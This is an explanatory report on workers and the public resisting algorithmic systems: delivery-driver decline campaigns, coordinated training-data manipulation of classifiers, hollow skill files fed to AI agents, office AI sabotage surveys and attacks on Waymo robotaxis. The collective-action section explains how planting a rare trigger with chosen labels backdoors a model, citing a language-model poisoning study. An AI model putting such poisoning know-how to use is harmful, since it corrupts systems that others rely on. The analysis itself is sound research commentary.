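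When there are more than 30 drivers, an order can escape to a non-member before it reaches $7. For a member to end up delivering it, the software has to pick members 13 times in a row, 12 times to decline and once to accept. If q is the share of members among the idle drivers, the chance of this is

q¹³

When half the idle drivers are members, members get about 1 in 8,200 orders. Even when 90% are members, they get only about a quarter. The rest go to non-members, often at a higher price because members have already declined them. For example, an order that four members have declined pays the next driver $5.

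In the model, average earnings across all drivers still rise, whatever the size of the campaign. But when there are too many drivers, non-members can collect most of the gain while members sit idle. Members do better than non-members only if the surplus of drivers is small or the campaign includes a large share of drivers. Real surpluses can be large, and one count in a big Asian city found between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers competing for fewer than 75 jobs.

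The campaign needs a somewhat smaller share of drivers as members to make joining worthwhile if the software considers only the drivers closest to the restaurant. The researchers found this by limiting each order to ten randomly chosen idle drivers, as a stand-in for the nearest ones.

The researchers suggested that members could reduce the surplus themselves by working in shifts. Suppose there are 50 drivers, of whom 40 are members, and the members divide into four six-hour shifts. If the other ten work all day, only 20 drivers are on the road at any time, fewer than the 30 needed, so members can hold out for $7. With 100 drivers and 80 members, the same plan leaves 40 on the road, which is still too many, and members make up only half of them instead of four-fifths. In the simulations, working in more shifts helped once the campaign was large enough, and the campaign had to be larger when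 there were more drivers.

Shifts would be harder to organise than the model suggests. Its orders arrive at the same rate all day, whereas real orders cluster around dinnertime, and few drivers would volunteer for a shift starting at 3 a.m. The model also assumes that the company doesn't respond. With 20 drivers for 30 drivers' work, a third of the orders would never arrive, and a real company would presumably recruit more drivers.

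Limited evidence from drivers suggests that declining low-paid orders raises earnings. In an informal test by members of a Facebook group, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined low-paid orders earned $21.15. The participants already believed in the strategy, and the test doesn't show what would happen if every driver used it. In Britain, James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, reported that the delivery company Deliveroo raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 while he refused it for 90 minutes. His report supports the campaigners' guess that refusals raise the pay for an order, at least on some apps and when no other courier takes it first.

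### How a small group can steer a learning system

DoorDash's pay increases seem to follow a fixed rule, which drivers have few ways to influence. Some platforms also use models that learn from workers' data, for example to decide which freelancers to show to a client. A much smaller group of workers may be able to influence these models than would be needed to influence a fixed rule. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of how large the group would have to be.

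In the theory, a platform trains a classifier on records that each have features, such as the text of a résumé, and a label, such as "web developer". A share α of the people who supply records belong to a group that coordinates what it submits. The platform therefore learns from a mixture:

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Here P₀ is the distribution of ordinary records, P* is the distribution of the group's altered records, and P is the distribution the platform receives. The group's members add a signal to their records, such as an unusual formatting symbol, and change the label to one they have agreed on, so that the model learns to associate the signal with that label. Success, written S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the chosen label to an ordinary record with the signal added.

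For a classifier that always picks the most probable label in its training data, Hardt and colleagues proved this lower bound:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

The term ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. The other term, Δ (delta), measures how strongly ordinary data favours some other label when the signal is present. It is the largest gap, over all records with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the chosen one. It is 0 if the chosen label is already the most likely and can be at most 1. The full version adds a term for classifiers that are less than optimal. Hardt and colleagues corrected this term in a 2024 revision.

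The bound reflects the balance between the group's records and ordinary records that contain the signal. The group's records support the chosen label, while the ordinary ones may support another. The number of group records grows with α and the number of ordinary records with 1 − α, but only the small fraction ξ of ordinary records that contain the signal count against the group.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 records and the group supplies 1% of them, so α = 0.01. The signal appears in one ordinary record in 10,000, so ξ = 0.0001. Assume the worst case for the group, Δ = 1. Then

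S(0.01) ≥ 1 − (0.99 / 0.01) × 1 × 0.0001 = 1 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.99

The model will give the chosen label to at least 99% of the records that carry the signal, because the platform has 1,000 records from the group that link the signal to the label and only about ten others that could contradict them. If the signal appeared in one in 1,000 ordinary records, the guarantee would fall to 90%. If it appeared in one in 100, about as many ordinary records as group records would carry it, and the guarantee would be only 1%. The group's success could therefore depend on which symbol it chose.

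If the signal never appears in ordinary data, ξ is zero and, according to the bound, a group of any size succeeds completely. This fits the 250-document study of backdoors in language models, which also used a very rare trigger. But the theory assumes that the platform learns the mixture perfectly. A real model needs a minimum number of examples to learn the signal, which is why 100 documents were not enough in that study.

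Members often can't change the label. They can then add the signal only to records that already have the label they want. The bound becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p) / (pα)) × ξ

where p is a minimum probability that ordinary data gives the chosen label, whatever the features. With the same 1% group and the same rare signal, the guarantee is 91% if p is 0.1 but only 1% if p is 0.01. This strategy therefore works much better if the platform's data leaves some real doubt about who deserves the label.

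Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different settings. After every 20 words, the simulated group inserted a small dash that ordinary résumés didn't use. When the group could also change the skill labels, it controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

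When the group could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the model added the chosen skill to its list of predictions but did not reliably put it first. The group did better when the researchers randomised some of the labels, as the theory predicts, because this weakened the competing evidence. It did worse when they trained the model for less time, and the spacing of the dashes hardly mattered.

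This simulation is good evidence for the theory but not for what freelancers could do in practice. No real group carried out the strategy, and the simulated platform did nothing to stop it. A signal that never appears in ordinary résumés is powerful, but a platform could easily find it by counting symbols and delete it before training. Drivers would have an even harder time, because the app itself records how long a trip took and whether the passenger cancelled.

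Technically, the dash is a backdoor trigger, but Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are pursuing legitimate interests. That seems right for freelancers who want the software to stop overlooking skills they have. But if the label is false, the strategy misleads clients and pushes better-qualified freelancers down the list. In either case it would be gaming rather than sabotage, unless the group wanted to make the classifier useless.

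The group also has to recruit members. Hardt and colleagues assume that joining has a cost c and that people who stay out still enjoy a share γ (gamma) of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If joining costs a fifth of what complete success would be worth, and outsiders get half the benefit, success has to reach 40% before a self-interested person would join. After that the group can sustain itself, but until then it depends on people who join against their own interest. The problem is worse for #DeclineNow because outsiders can gain more than members where drivers are plentiful.

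### Rival groups, mistakes and privacy

The simplest version of the theory assumes a single group whose members all follow instructions. Later work dropped these assumptions, and its findings were mostly unfavourable to organisers.

Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, used the same collection of résumés but had two groups act at once. Each group inserted a different symbol and wanted a different job category, so neither could have expected a conflict. In one test, each group succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but success fell to about 25% when both acted together. This happened because the program that converts text into tokens for the model had no separate token for either symbol and turned both into the same one, so the model received identical signals with contradictory labels.

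Neither symbol appeared in ordinary résumés, so according to the original bound both should have been ideal. In another test, with symbols that occasionally appeared in ordinary text, the groups did not interfere with each other in this way. When few people took part, a second group helped the first. Two groups that used different symbols but wanted the same label also didn't noticeably hurt each other.

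*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to any number of groups by subtracting a penalty for competition. For an optimal classifier, the penalty is the share of a rival's records that carry the first group's signal, multiplied by the ratio of the combined size of all rivals with other goals to the size of the first group. If the 1% group in the earlier example has one rival of equal size, and a tenth of the rival's records carry the first group's signal, the bound falls from 99% to about 89%. If all of them carry it, the bound no longer guarantees any success.

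Organisers would need to know about their rivals to use this formula. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives bounds that a group can calculate from its own data and whatever partial knowledge it has of the others. A group that knows less gets a more pessimistic estimate. The bounds held in tests on classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census records.

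Members who misunderstand the instructions can harm a group as much as a rival can. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated a group in which some members used the wrong symbol and a random label. When the group had 0.5% of the résumés, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as the share of mistaken members rose. A group half that size did better with 10% of its members making mistakes than the larger group did with 40%.

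The training set in these tests had 20,000 résumés, so the larger group had 100 members and the smaller group had 50. About 60 members of the larger group followed the instructions, compared with about 45 of the smaller group. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, which suggests that the incorrect ones weakened the signal. Mistakes in the symbol alone did much less damage than mistakes in both symbol and label. These results give organisers a reason to prioritise clear instructions over fast recruitment.

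Privacy protections also make collective action harder. A platform can train its model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise to every adjustment of the model. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on the résumés, two collections of images and a set of bank marketing records. In every case, stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed.

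A company could adopt differential privacy to weaken organised workers and present it as a benefit to them. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has done so. The defence works by adding noise, which would also make the model less accurate for everyone. Workers may want some of this protection, since a platform that could identify the members of a group could also punish them.

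### How platforms responded and who else bears the cost

Platforms have mostly responded by withholding information, changing the rules or penalising drivers. Before dynamic pricing, Uber showed UK drivers the passenger's fare in their weekly earnings reports. After it removed the fares, some drivers asked their passengers instead. One driver told Binns and colleagues that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber then banned drivers from asking. Around the end of 2024, it began to show drivers its average cut for the week, but it still didn't show its cut of each trip.

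Uber has said that it does not permit coordinated log-offs and has technical safeguards against them. Dynamic pricing may also have made such schemes harder, because drivers can no longer easily predict how the software will respond, though there is no evidence that Uber introduced it for this reason. Gojek and Grab try to detect location-faking apps and suspend drivers who use them. DoorDash gives some advantages to drivers who accept a high proportion of orders, and drivers who join #DeclineNow may lose them. One commenter in a #DeclineNow group thought the companies had a simpler answer, which was to keep "rotating in new people" who didn't know better than to accept low offers. The model supports this worry, because in it a steady supply of newcomers defeats the campaign.

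Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what any of these practices cost the platforms. The effects on other people are easier to trace. When drivers stage a shortage at an airport, passengers pay higher fares, and those who land late at night may have no other way home. Customers of #DeclineNow drivers may wait longer for dinner, and if no other courier accepts the order, they could wait as long as Farrar held out. But this delay is an ordinary result of offering too little for a job, and the company can end it by paying more.

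Hanging phones in trees and faking locations mainly takes work from other drivers. An Amazon Flex driver who waited near the store without a planted phone lost jobs to people who were further away. These practices are therefore harder to defend as resistance than #DeclineNow, which raises pay even for drivers who don't take part. Passengers may also wait longer than the app predicted if the driver isn't where the map shows.

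The risk to road safety is probably small for most of these practices. Drivers who log off at an airport are parked. A motorcycle courier who has to keep declining low offers may spend more time looking at a phone, but so may one who keeps checking for work. The truck drivers' case is more serious. The devices they smashed enforce limits on driving hours, which exist because tired drivers cause crashes. Some truckers also shared log-in details, which could let a driver who had reached the limit keep driving under another person's name. Truckers may have good reasons to resent constant monitoring, but evading it also endangers other people on the road.

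## Office workers who resist training their AI replacements

An office worker may be the only person who knows how to do her particular job, so an employer who wants an AI system to copy her depends on what she writes down. Chinese office workers began sharing ways to exploit this dependence in spring 2026, after a young researcher published a program that turns colleagues' know-how into instructions for software.

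### Turning a colleague into a file

Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released the program, colleague.skill, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. He built it in four hours, according to Hou's China Daily article *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026). Its slogan, "Transforming cold farewells into warm skills", reads like a spoof, but Zhou said he also had a serious purpose, to preserve the knowledge that usually disappears when someone leaves a company.

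A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports, presentations and workflow documents. The program turns them into a "skill", a written workflow for an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks such as editing files as well as answer questions). The skill also describes how the colleague communicates, so the agent can imitate their style.

Chinese users called this "distilling" a person, after the technique of training a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one. The comparison is loose, because a skill file gives a model instructions without changing its parameters. Xiao Bo, an AI product manager, compared agents that use these files to actors who play different roles with the same brain. A bad file therefore misleads only the agents that use it, and the employer can fix it by rewriting it, which is much easier than repairing a model trained on poisoned data.

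The idea was believable because some employers already wanted something similar. Industry insiders told Hou that some companies require their staff to "submit skills". At a gaming media company in Shandong province, an AI clone of a man who had resigned answered employees' routine questions, organised spreadsheets and sent calendar invitations. He had agreed to this. An anonymous source at the company said the clone was not as smart as he was.

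Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, describes similar practices in the United States. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said the team's experience had been turned into AI skills for reviewing code. Meta began collecting employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, and some employees called the company an "employee data extraction factory". Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company, but her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the script herself.

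Dan Adika, the chief executive of the software company WalkMe, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, that employees who help to build a "company brain" are "putting a sword on your neck". In his example, a manager with a team of ten could get by with three once an AI system had learned what the team knew, with two people making decisions and one checking the AI's work. Adika sells software to companies that are adopting AI, so he has a reason to make the technology sound powerful, but his example explains why a conscientious employee might hesitate to help.

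### Correct but useless

Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, published a tool called anti-distillation.skill. A worker gives it the document her employer asked for, and it returns a version that looks complete and professional but lacks the core knowledge. It keeps the full version as a private backup. Caixin Global describes the replacement text as "correct but useless nonsense".

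China Daily tried the tool on a piece of editorial advice. The original advice was to open a feature with a character in a specific scene and reveal the theme through the character's dialogue, mannerisms or a critical decision. The tool's version began, "In feature writing, the opening can take different forms", and made the choice depend on the effect the writer wants.

An agent following a skill file of true but unhelpful advice would presumably open an article however the underlying model usually does. The employer loses the benefit of the worker's experience, but the agent should do no worse than one with no skill file. The Philadelphia fur cutters in Pouget's pamphlet did more harm, because their altered patterns made every coat the wrong size.

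An employee who tells her manager that she won't write down how she makes decisions is refusing. One who submits a file without the useful details is harder to classify. Nothing in the file is false, so submitting it resembles a data strike, but she presents it as complete and her employer may rely on it. In this respect she is like a courier who accepts jobs and abandons them halfway. If she objects to how the company plans to use the agent, submitting the file is a mild form of sabotage. Deng said her aim was to resist malicious uses of AI, not AI itself, according to Global Neighbours, a site that reposted Caixin's article.

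Other workers hold back only part of what they know. A tool called keep-a-hand.skill helps them identify the skills that would be hardest to replace, such as critical judgement. They withhold these and hand over a file of standard procedures. This is refusal if the employer knows the file covers only procedures, but it is closer to sabotage if the worker presents it as a full account of her job.

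It is unclear how many workers have done either. Deng's tool attracted more than four million views in four days, but many viewers were probably just curious or amused. The same craze produced a boss.skill, a mentor.skill and imitations of Warren Buffett and Steve Jobs. Nobody has published a count of employees who submitted a hollow file, and the best-documented use of the tool is China Daily's own test. The evidence that companies clone their staff is slightly better, but it comes from one anonymous source describing the Shandong company, which may not have used Zhou's program.

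An employer may also struggle to tell whether a worker has deliberately left useful knowledge out of a file. Xiao thinks some knowledge, like a craftsman's sense of touch, can hardly be written down. Another product manager, Zheng Jianan, pointed out that a clone is a snapshot, while the real person keeps learning. If a clone gives bland advice, its source might be a saboteur or just someone who is bad at explaining their work.

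Workers have some legal protection if the clone does replace them. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that courts in several Chinese cities have ruled for such employees. But a worker who wins in court has already lost her job, and training the clone on a file with little useful content might make her harder to replace in the first place.

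### Who the 29% are

Outside China, the usual evidence for sabotage in offices is the survey by Writer and Workplace Intelligence that Angelo reported in April 2026. In it, 29% of workers, and 44% of Generation Z workers, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The two companies surveyed 2,400 people between December 2025 and January 2026, but half were senior executives. According to ITPro, the 29% refers to the 1,200 employees, so it represents about 350 people.

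Many of these employees were managers. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) describes its whole sample as 50% senior executives, 25% managers and 25% staff without a management role. Employees had to be using generative AI at work to take part, so the survey excluded the firmest opponents of AI, and anyone in it who "refused to use AI" must still have been using some.

Writer's press release gives examples of the acts it counts as sabotage, but not the share of employees who admitted to each. Wilkins's *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won’t Take Their Job* also lists using low-quality AI output without fixing it. Angelo also mentions employees who tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective, but doesn't say how many.

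Two of the acts on these lists are more common than the supposed sabotage. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. At least one in six of them must have been outside the 29% counted as saboteurs, even though the press release gives this act as an example of sabotage. The survey apparently counted people partly by how they described their behaviour. In a study by Workplace Intelligence and the software company GoTo, reported by Fortune (2026), 43% of employees had used AI-generated content that they suspected was poor or contained errors. People do this when they are busy, so it is weak evidence of their opinion of AI.

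TechCentral, a South African technology site, makes a similar criticism. Employees often use unapproved chatbots because the official ones are slower, less capable or not yet available. These workers want AI enough to break the rules to use it, which is almost the opposite of resisting it.

The reasons people gave also don't match the headlines well. Among those who admitted to sabotage, 30% said they feared AI would take their job. That is about 9% of the employees surveyed, or roughly 100 people. In the same group, 28% cited security problems with the technology, which could be a good reason to avoid a tool, 26% blamed a badly executed AI strategy, and 20% said AI added to their workload.

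Writer sells AI agents, so it also has a commercial interest in the survey's results. Its report advises employers to reduce resistance by "investing in higher-quality AI platforms and partners". Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* describes the survey as work for a client and includes a testimonial praising the firm's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist". This doesn't mean the numbers are false, but a broad definition of sabotage helps Writer sell its products as the remedy.

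### How many degrade work on purpose

The 2025 edition is more useful because the companies published figures for individual acts. Writer (2025) surveyed 800 executives and 800 employees, all American according to The Star's *Survey* (2025), and 31% of the employees counted as saboteurs. The figures in the table come from Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025), and the classification is based on this report's definition.

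| Act | Share of employees | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Security risk |
| Using AI tools the employer doesn't permit | 20% | Rule-breaking |
| Knowing about an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | Usually negligence |
| Refusing AI tools, AI outputs or AI training | About 10%, including the row below | Refusal |
| Tampering with metrics so that AI seems to underperform, or deliberately producing poor output | About 10%, including the row above | Sabotage |

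The last two rows share a figure because Writer listed these behaviors together, joined by "or", and reported that "1 out of 10 workers" did them. If one in ten did at least one of them, the share who deliberately degraded output or metrics was probably below 10%, since some of the group only refused. If one in ten did each of them, the share was between 10% and 20%, depending on how many people did both. The first reading fits the wording better, and Workplace Insight seems to share it. It would mean that fewer than 80 of the 800 employees deliberately degraded output or metrics, less than a third of those counted as saboteurs in the survey.

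The 2026 share may be similar, but this can't be checked without figures for each act. Both editions also rely on self-reports. Some saboteurs presumably kept quiet, and some employees who disliked a tool may have described carelessness as protest.

The two editions of the survey don't show that sabotage is growing. The overall figure fell from 31% to 29%, which could be chance, and the second survey covered several European countries as well as the United States. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares 44% of Generation Z in 2026 with 41% the year before, but the earlier figure also included Millennials. Other reports changed what the figure meant. Shein (2025), in *AI Backlash and Sabotage Inside Companies*, described the 31% as employees who refused to use AI tools or outputs, although far more of them had used tools their employers did not allow.

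In June 2026 Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, surveyed 1,005 American workers. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, according to *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is higher than Writer's figure, but "resisting" can mean as little as putting off a new program. Thirteen percent had faked AI use by appearing to use a tool while doing the task by hand. Only 6% believed their managers accurately understood how often employees used the tools.

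In WalkMe's survey of 2,037 working Americans, 28.3% admitted in 2026 to having pretended in a meeting to know about AI, down from 45.2% a year earlier. These people, like those who fake AI use, are mostly trying to look cooperative. Neither survey gives a figure for deliberately degraded work, so Writer's figure of one in ten still has no independent check.

### How an employer could be misled

A few employees could still cause trouble if the company relies on what they report. Dean Furman, who trains South African companies to use AI, told TechCentral that some employees don't want their managers to know that a two-day task now takes them 20 minutes. If such an employee reported that the task took a day and a half, the manager would conclude that AI saves a quarter of the time rather than about 98%, and might cancel a tool that works very well.

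Hiding the time saved is closer to the slow work that Flynn recommended than to sabotage of the AI system, which performs as well as before. Pay may also be part of the employee's motive. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations and found that after 2023, real wage growth in those most exposed to AI fell 6.7 percentage points behind the rest. They found no significant effect on employment. Economists disagree about whether AI is holding down wages, but if employers are keeping the gains, hiding the time saved lets an employee take a share of them as free time.

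Employees who only pretend to use an AI tool can make it look better than it is. If an experienced employee writes a report without AI but credits the tool, the tool appears to write as well as that employee, though no faster. A manager who believes this might let the employee go. Deliberately submitting bad AI output makes the tool look worse than it is. A company where some employees do each can't assume that the errors cancel out, because they may affect different teams and tasks.

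Documentation that leaves out important knowledge causes problems once its author has left and someone needs that knowledge. An AI agent working from it will give general advice in a confident tone, and a new employee may not realise that the company once had a better answer. People also use handover notes, so the omissions affect them as well as the AI system. The author's former colleagues will probably have to fill the gaps, though most of them had no say in the decision to build the agent.

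The problems get worse if a company builds an agent from both kinds of bad information. The company might use performance figures to choose whose work the agent should copy, and then ask that person for a skill file. False figures may lead it to choose the wrong person, and the agent will learn little from anyone who leaves the important details out of the file. The company might then judge the agent by ratings from the same staff, who could mark it down to protect their jobs or approve its work without reading it. A manager could catch much of this by giving the agent real tasks and having someone outside the team check the results.

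This chain of errors is plausible, but no company appears to have publicly traced a failed AI project or a financial loss to employees who falsified metrics or submitted hollow files. In Writer's 2026 survey, 76% of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future, and 67% believed that an unapproved AI tool had already caused a data leak or security breach. Both figures measure executives' beliefs rather than confirmed incidents, and the second concerns a different kind of harm.

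Companies can also blame sabotage for AI projects that were going badly for other reasons, such as weak tools or the lack of a real plan. Only 29% of the executives saw significant returns from generative AI, and 39% had no formal strategy for earning revenue from it. 75% admitted that their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for guidance. In WalkMe's survey, fewer than a quarter of workers said that AI worked on the first try.

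Workers who resist AI can lose their jobs. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, while EMARKETER reports that only 27% of employees thought they could lose their job for refusing. Secret sabotage carries a similar risk. An employee who slows down her own work to make the AI look slow also looks slow herself, and she can't explain why without admitting what she did.

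## Attacks on robotaxis

Anyone can walk up to a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, at a traffic light, whereas misleading an employer's AI system usually requires a job at the company. Most reported attacks in the United States have been on cars belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that by early December 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 4 million a week.

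Robotaxis are scattered and unguarded, like the threshing machines that farm labourers broke in 1830. But many farmers were half willing to lose their machines, whereas Waymo has spent billions of dollars on its cars and can replace the few that attackers destroy. Attacks on vehicles can also hurt the people on board. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* reports that in 1829 millworkers who had lost their jobs threw stones at a steam carriage travelling from London to Bath and injured its stoker.

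### Chandler, the traffic cones and Chinatown

Waymo began testing its vans in Chandler, Arizona, near Phoenix, in 2017. People there attacked driverless vehicles nearly two dozen times in two years, according to *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a news report reprinted by Safe Home Alabama. One October day, a man slashed a tyre on a van waiting at an intersection and fled on foot; his motive is unknown. In 2018 another man pointed a revolver at a van with a Waymo employee inside. He told police that he despised the vehicles, and mentioned the Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in neighbouring Tempe that March. Gizmodo Australia describes police reports from 2020 onwards of people in the area throwing eggs at the cars, damaging them or making implied threats.

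The clearest organised opposition came from Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that in July 2023 encouraged people to immobilise robotaxis with traffic cones. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reports that the group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare". The protest followed incidents in which, according to critics, driverless cars had crashed into a bus and run over a dog.

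Placing cones on robotaxis was sabotage, because the protesters disabled the cars out of opposition to them. It was reversible, like the Nottinghamshire knitters' first raids, because a car could drive again once somebody removed the cone. Waymo nevertheless called the protest vandalism and said it would call the police on anyone who interfered with its cars.

Safe Street Rebel timed its campaign for a vote on expanding robotaxi services in the city, and the state regulator approved the expansion that August. Two months later California suspended the permit of Waymo's rival Cruise because a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after an accident and the authorities felt the company had not told them enough about it. The cones had little to do with the suspension.

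In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed an empty Waymo that had stopped at a street party during Lunar New Year celebrations. People broke its windows, and someone threw in a lit firework that set the car on fire. Onlookers cheered, but Mollman could not tell whether the crowd bore the car malice or the celebrations had got out of hand. Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won't help build a better future* notes that it is easy to make the fire into a story about hostility to technology, although what started the attack is unclear. Prosecutors later charged a 14-year-old with vandalism, according to TechYes' *A 14-year-old is charged in fire that destroyed a driverless Waymo vehicle*.

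That June somebody slashed tyres on Waymo cars in San Francisco on 17 occasions in three days. San Francisco District Attorney (2024) announced 17 counts of vandalism against a suspect, Burton, who pleaded not guilty. KQED's *Man charged in 17 Waymo tire slashings* reports that police also accused Burton of attacking a rental car, the tow truck that came to fetch it and five ordinary vehicles with people in them. The slashings may therefore not have been a campaign against robotaxis, which may just have been easy targets because nobody was inside to intervene.

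### Los Angeles and Denver

Los Angeles had its first large attack in January 2025, when a crowd tore a door off an empty Waymo, broke all its windows and flattened a tyre. A post on X suggested that about 40 people took part. A Waymo spokesperson said in a statement that "these types of events are rare," according to KTLA's *Vandals in Southern California attack Waymo driverless taxi*. Nobody has established a motive.

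The best-known attack came on 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by the federal immigration agency, ICE. Protesters downtown surrounded several Waymos, smashed their windows, sprayed anti-ICE slogans on them and set some on fire. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong, 2025) says at least five burned, while *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo's vehicles* (Santa Monica Daily Press) says the crowd surrounded five and burned three. Waymo counted at least six damaged cars over several days, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025).

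Waymo said it had "no reason to believe" that the protesters had singled out its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. The company would prefer this explanation, but it has some support. The crowds also destroyed rental scooters, and a parked robotaxi is easy to burn if nobody defends it. But Los Angeles police had already used footage from Waymo's cameras in investigations, and some protesters apparently saw the cars as surveillance devices. Burning a car for that reason would count as sabotage because it opposed a use of AI, while burning one only because it was there would be rioting. The slogans were about ICE, so they don't show why the cars were burned.

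In Denver, where Waymo started its service in September 2026, one man seems to have repeatedly blocked its cars in the street and thrown eggs at them. Waymo counts at least 30 such attacks, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo, so Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that the man may resent driverless cabs. If so, he resembles the Yorkshire croppers more than anyone in Chinatown did, because the cabs could take his job. But the car's ownership is the only evidence for this. He has left no demands, and as of early December the police had not identified him.

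### How an attacker can hold a car in place

Attackers can trap a robotaxi because it is designed to avoid hitting people. The car detects people around it with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software then looks for a path that keeps clear of them. If somebody stands in front of the car, or so close that any movement might hurt them, the car waits.

Waiting for someone who is blocking the way is nearly always the right thing for a robotaxi to do. The person might be a child, a drunk or a police officer directing traffic, and waiting takes only a little time. But it also means that anyone can rely on the car to stay where it is, while the driver of an ordinary taxi might lose patience.

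People who don't oppose AI have also taken advantage of this. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, who repeatedly asked them to move. According to KQED, the car's display showed a message that help would come shortly. That year another passenger filmed a man who tried the door handle, knocked on the window, waved a knife and then walked away.

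The first well-documented attack on passengers by someone who openly objected to the technology happened in San Francisco in January 2026. Doug Fulop, a tech worker, was riding home in a Waymo with two other people when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Fulop called the emergency services and Waymo's support line. Waymo told him that he could not drive the car himself and that it could not instruct the car to move while someone was standing nearby. After six minutes, the man moved towards a crowd of onlookers, far enough from the car for it to drive away. The Autopian says the crowd was supporting him.

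The attack of 9 May 2026 lasted longer and did more damage. *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026) and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describe it based on what the passenger, Sherman Watson, told the San Francisco Chronicle. Late that night, Watson was in the front passenger seat when his Waymo pulled up to a traffic light at Pierce and Lombard streets, in San Francisco's Marina District. The road was empty except for a person approaching.

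Two men attacked the Waymo while Watson was inside. One grabbed the bumper, and the car did not move after that. Watson wanted to sound the horn but had no way to. He asked Waymo's remote support staff to move the car, but they declined. Meanwhile, the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows, including the windshield in front of him. The attack lasted about ten minutes, and Watson thought the men would kill him. He later reported a possible cut from the glass and looked for a therapist.

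Remote support had given Fulop a similar answer four months earlier, so the refusal in May looks like company policy rather than one employee's bad judgement. Watson then asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack. It refused, apparently on the grounds that he had no proper legal basis for the request. The police classified the attack as malicious mischief, and Barmann reports that they can't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wants to press charges. Neither Barmann nor the database gives a motive for the attack, so the two men may have been opponents of robotaxis or ordinary vandals.

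### Whether the car should be able to drive away

One argument for letting a robotaxi drive away from attackers is that a taxi driver would do so. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, says that human drivers are also "the captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens on board. Waymo has removed the driver but replaced only the driving. Passengers can call the emergency services, but Watson's attackers had ten minutes, in which they could have done much worse. Cars that sometimes drove off would also be less tempting to attack.

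The main difficulty is that software would have to recognise attackers. Suppose that for every attack, robotaxis encounter 1,000 harmless people who stand too close, such as tourists taking photographs or drunks leaning on the car. A program that classified 99% of each group correctly would recognise almost every attacker, but it would also mistake ten harmless people for attackers. These figures are invented, but harmless encounters surely far outnumber attacks, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has many of them.

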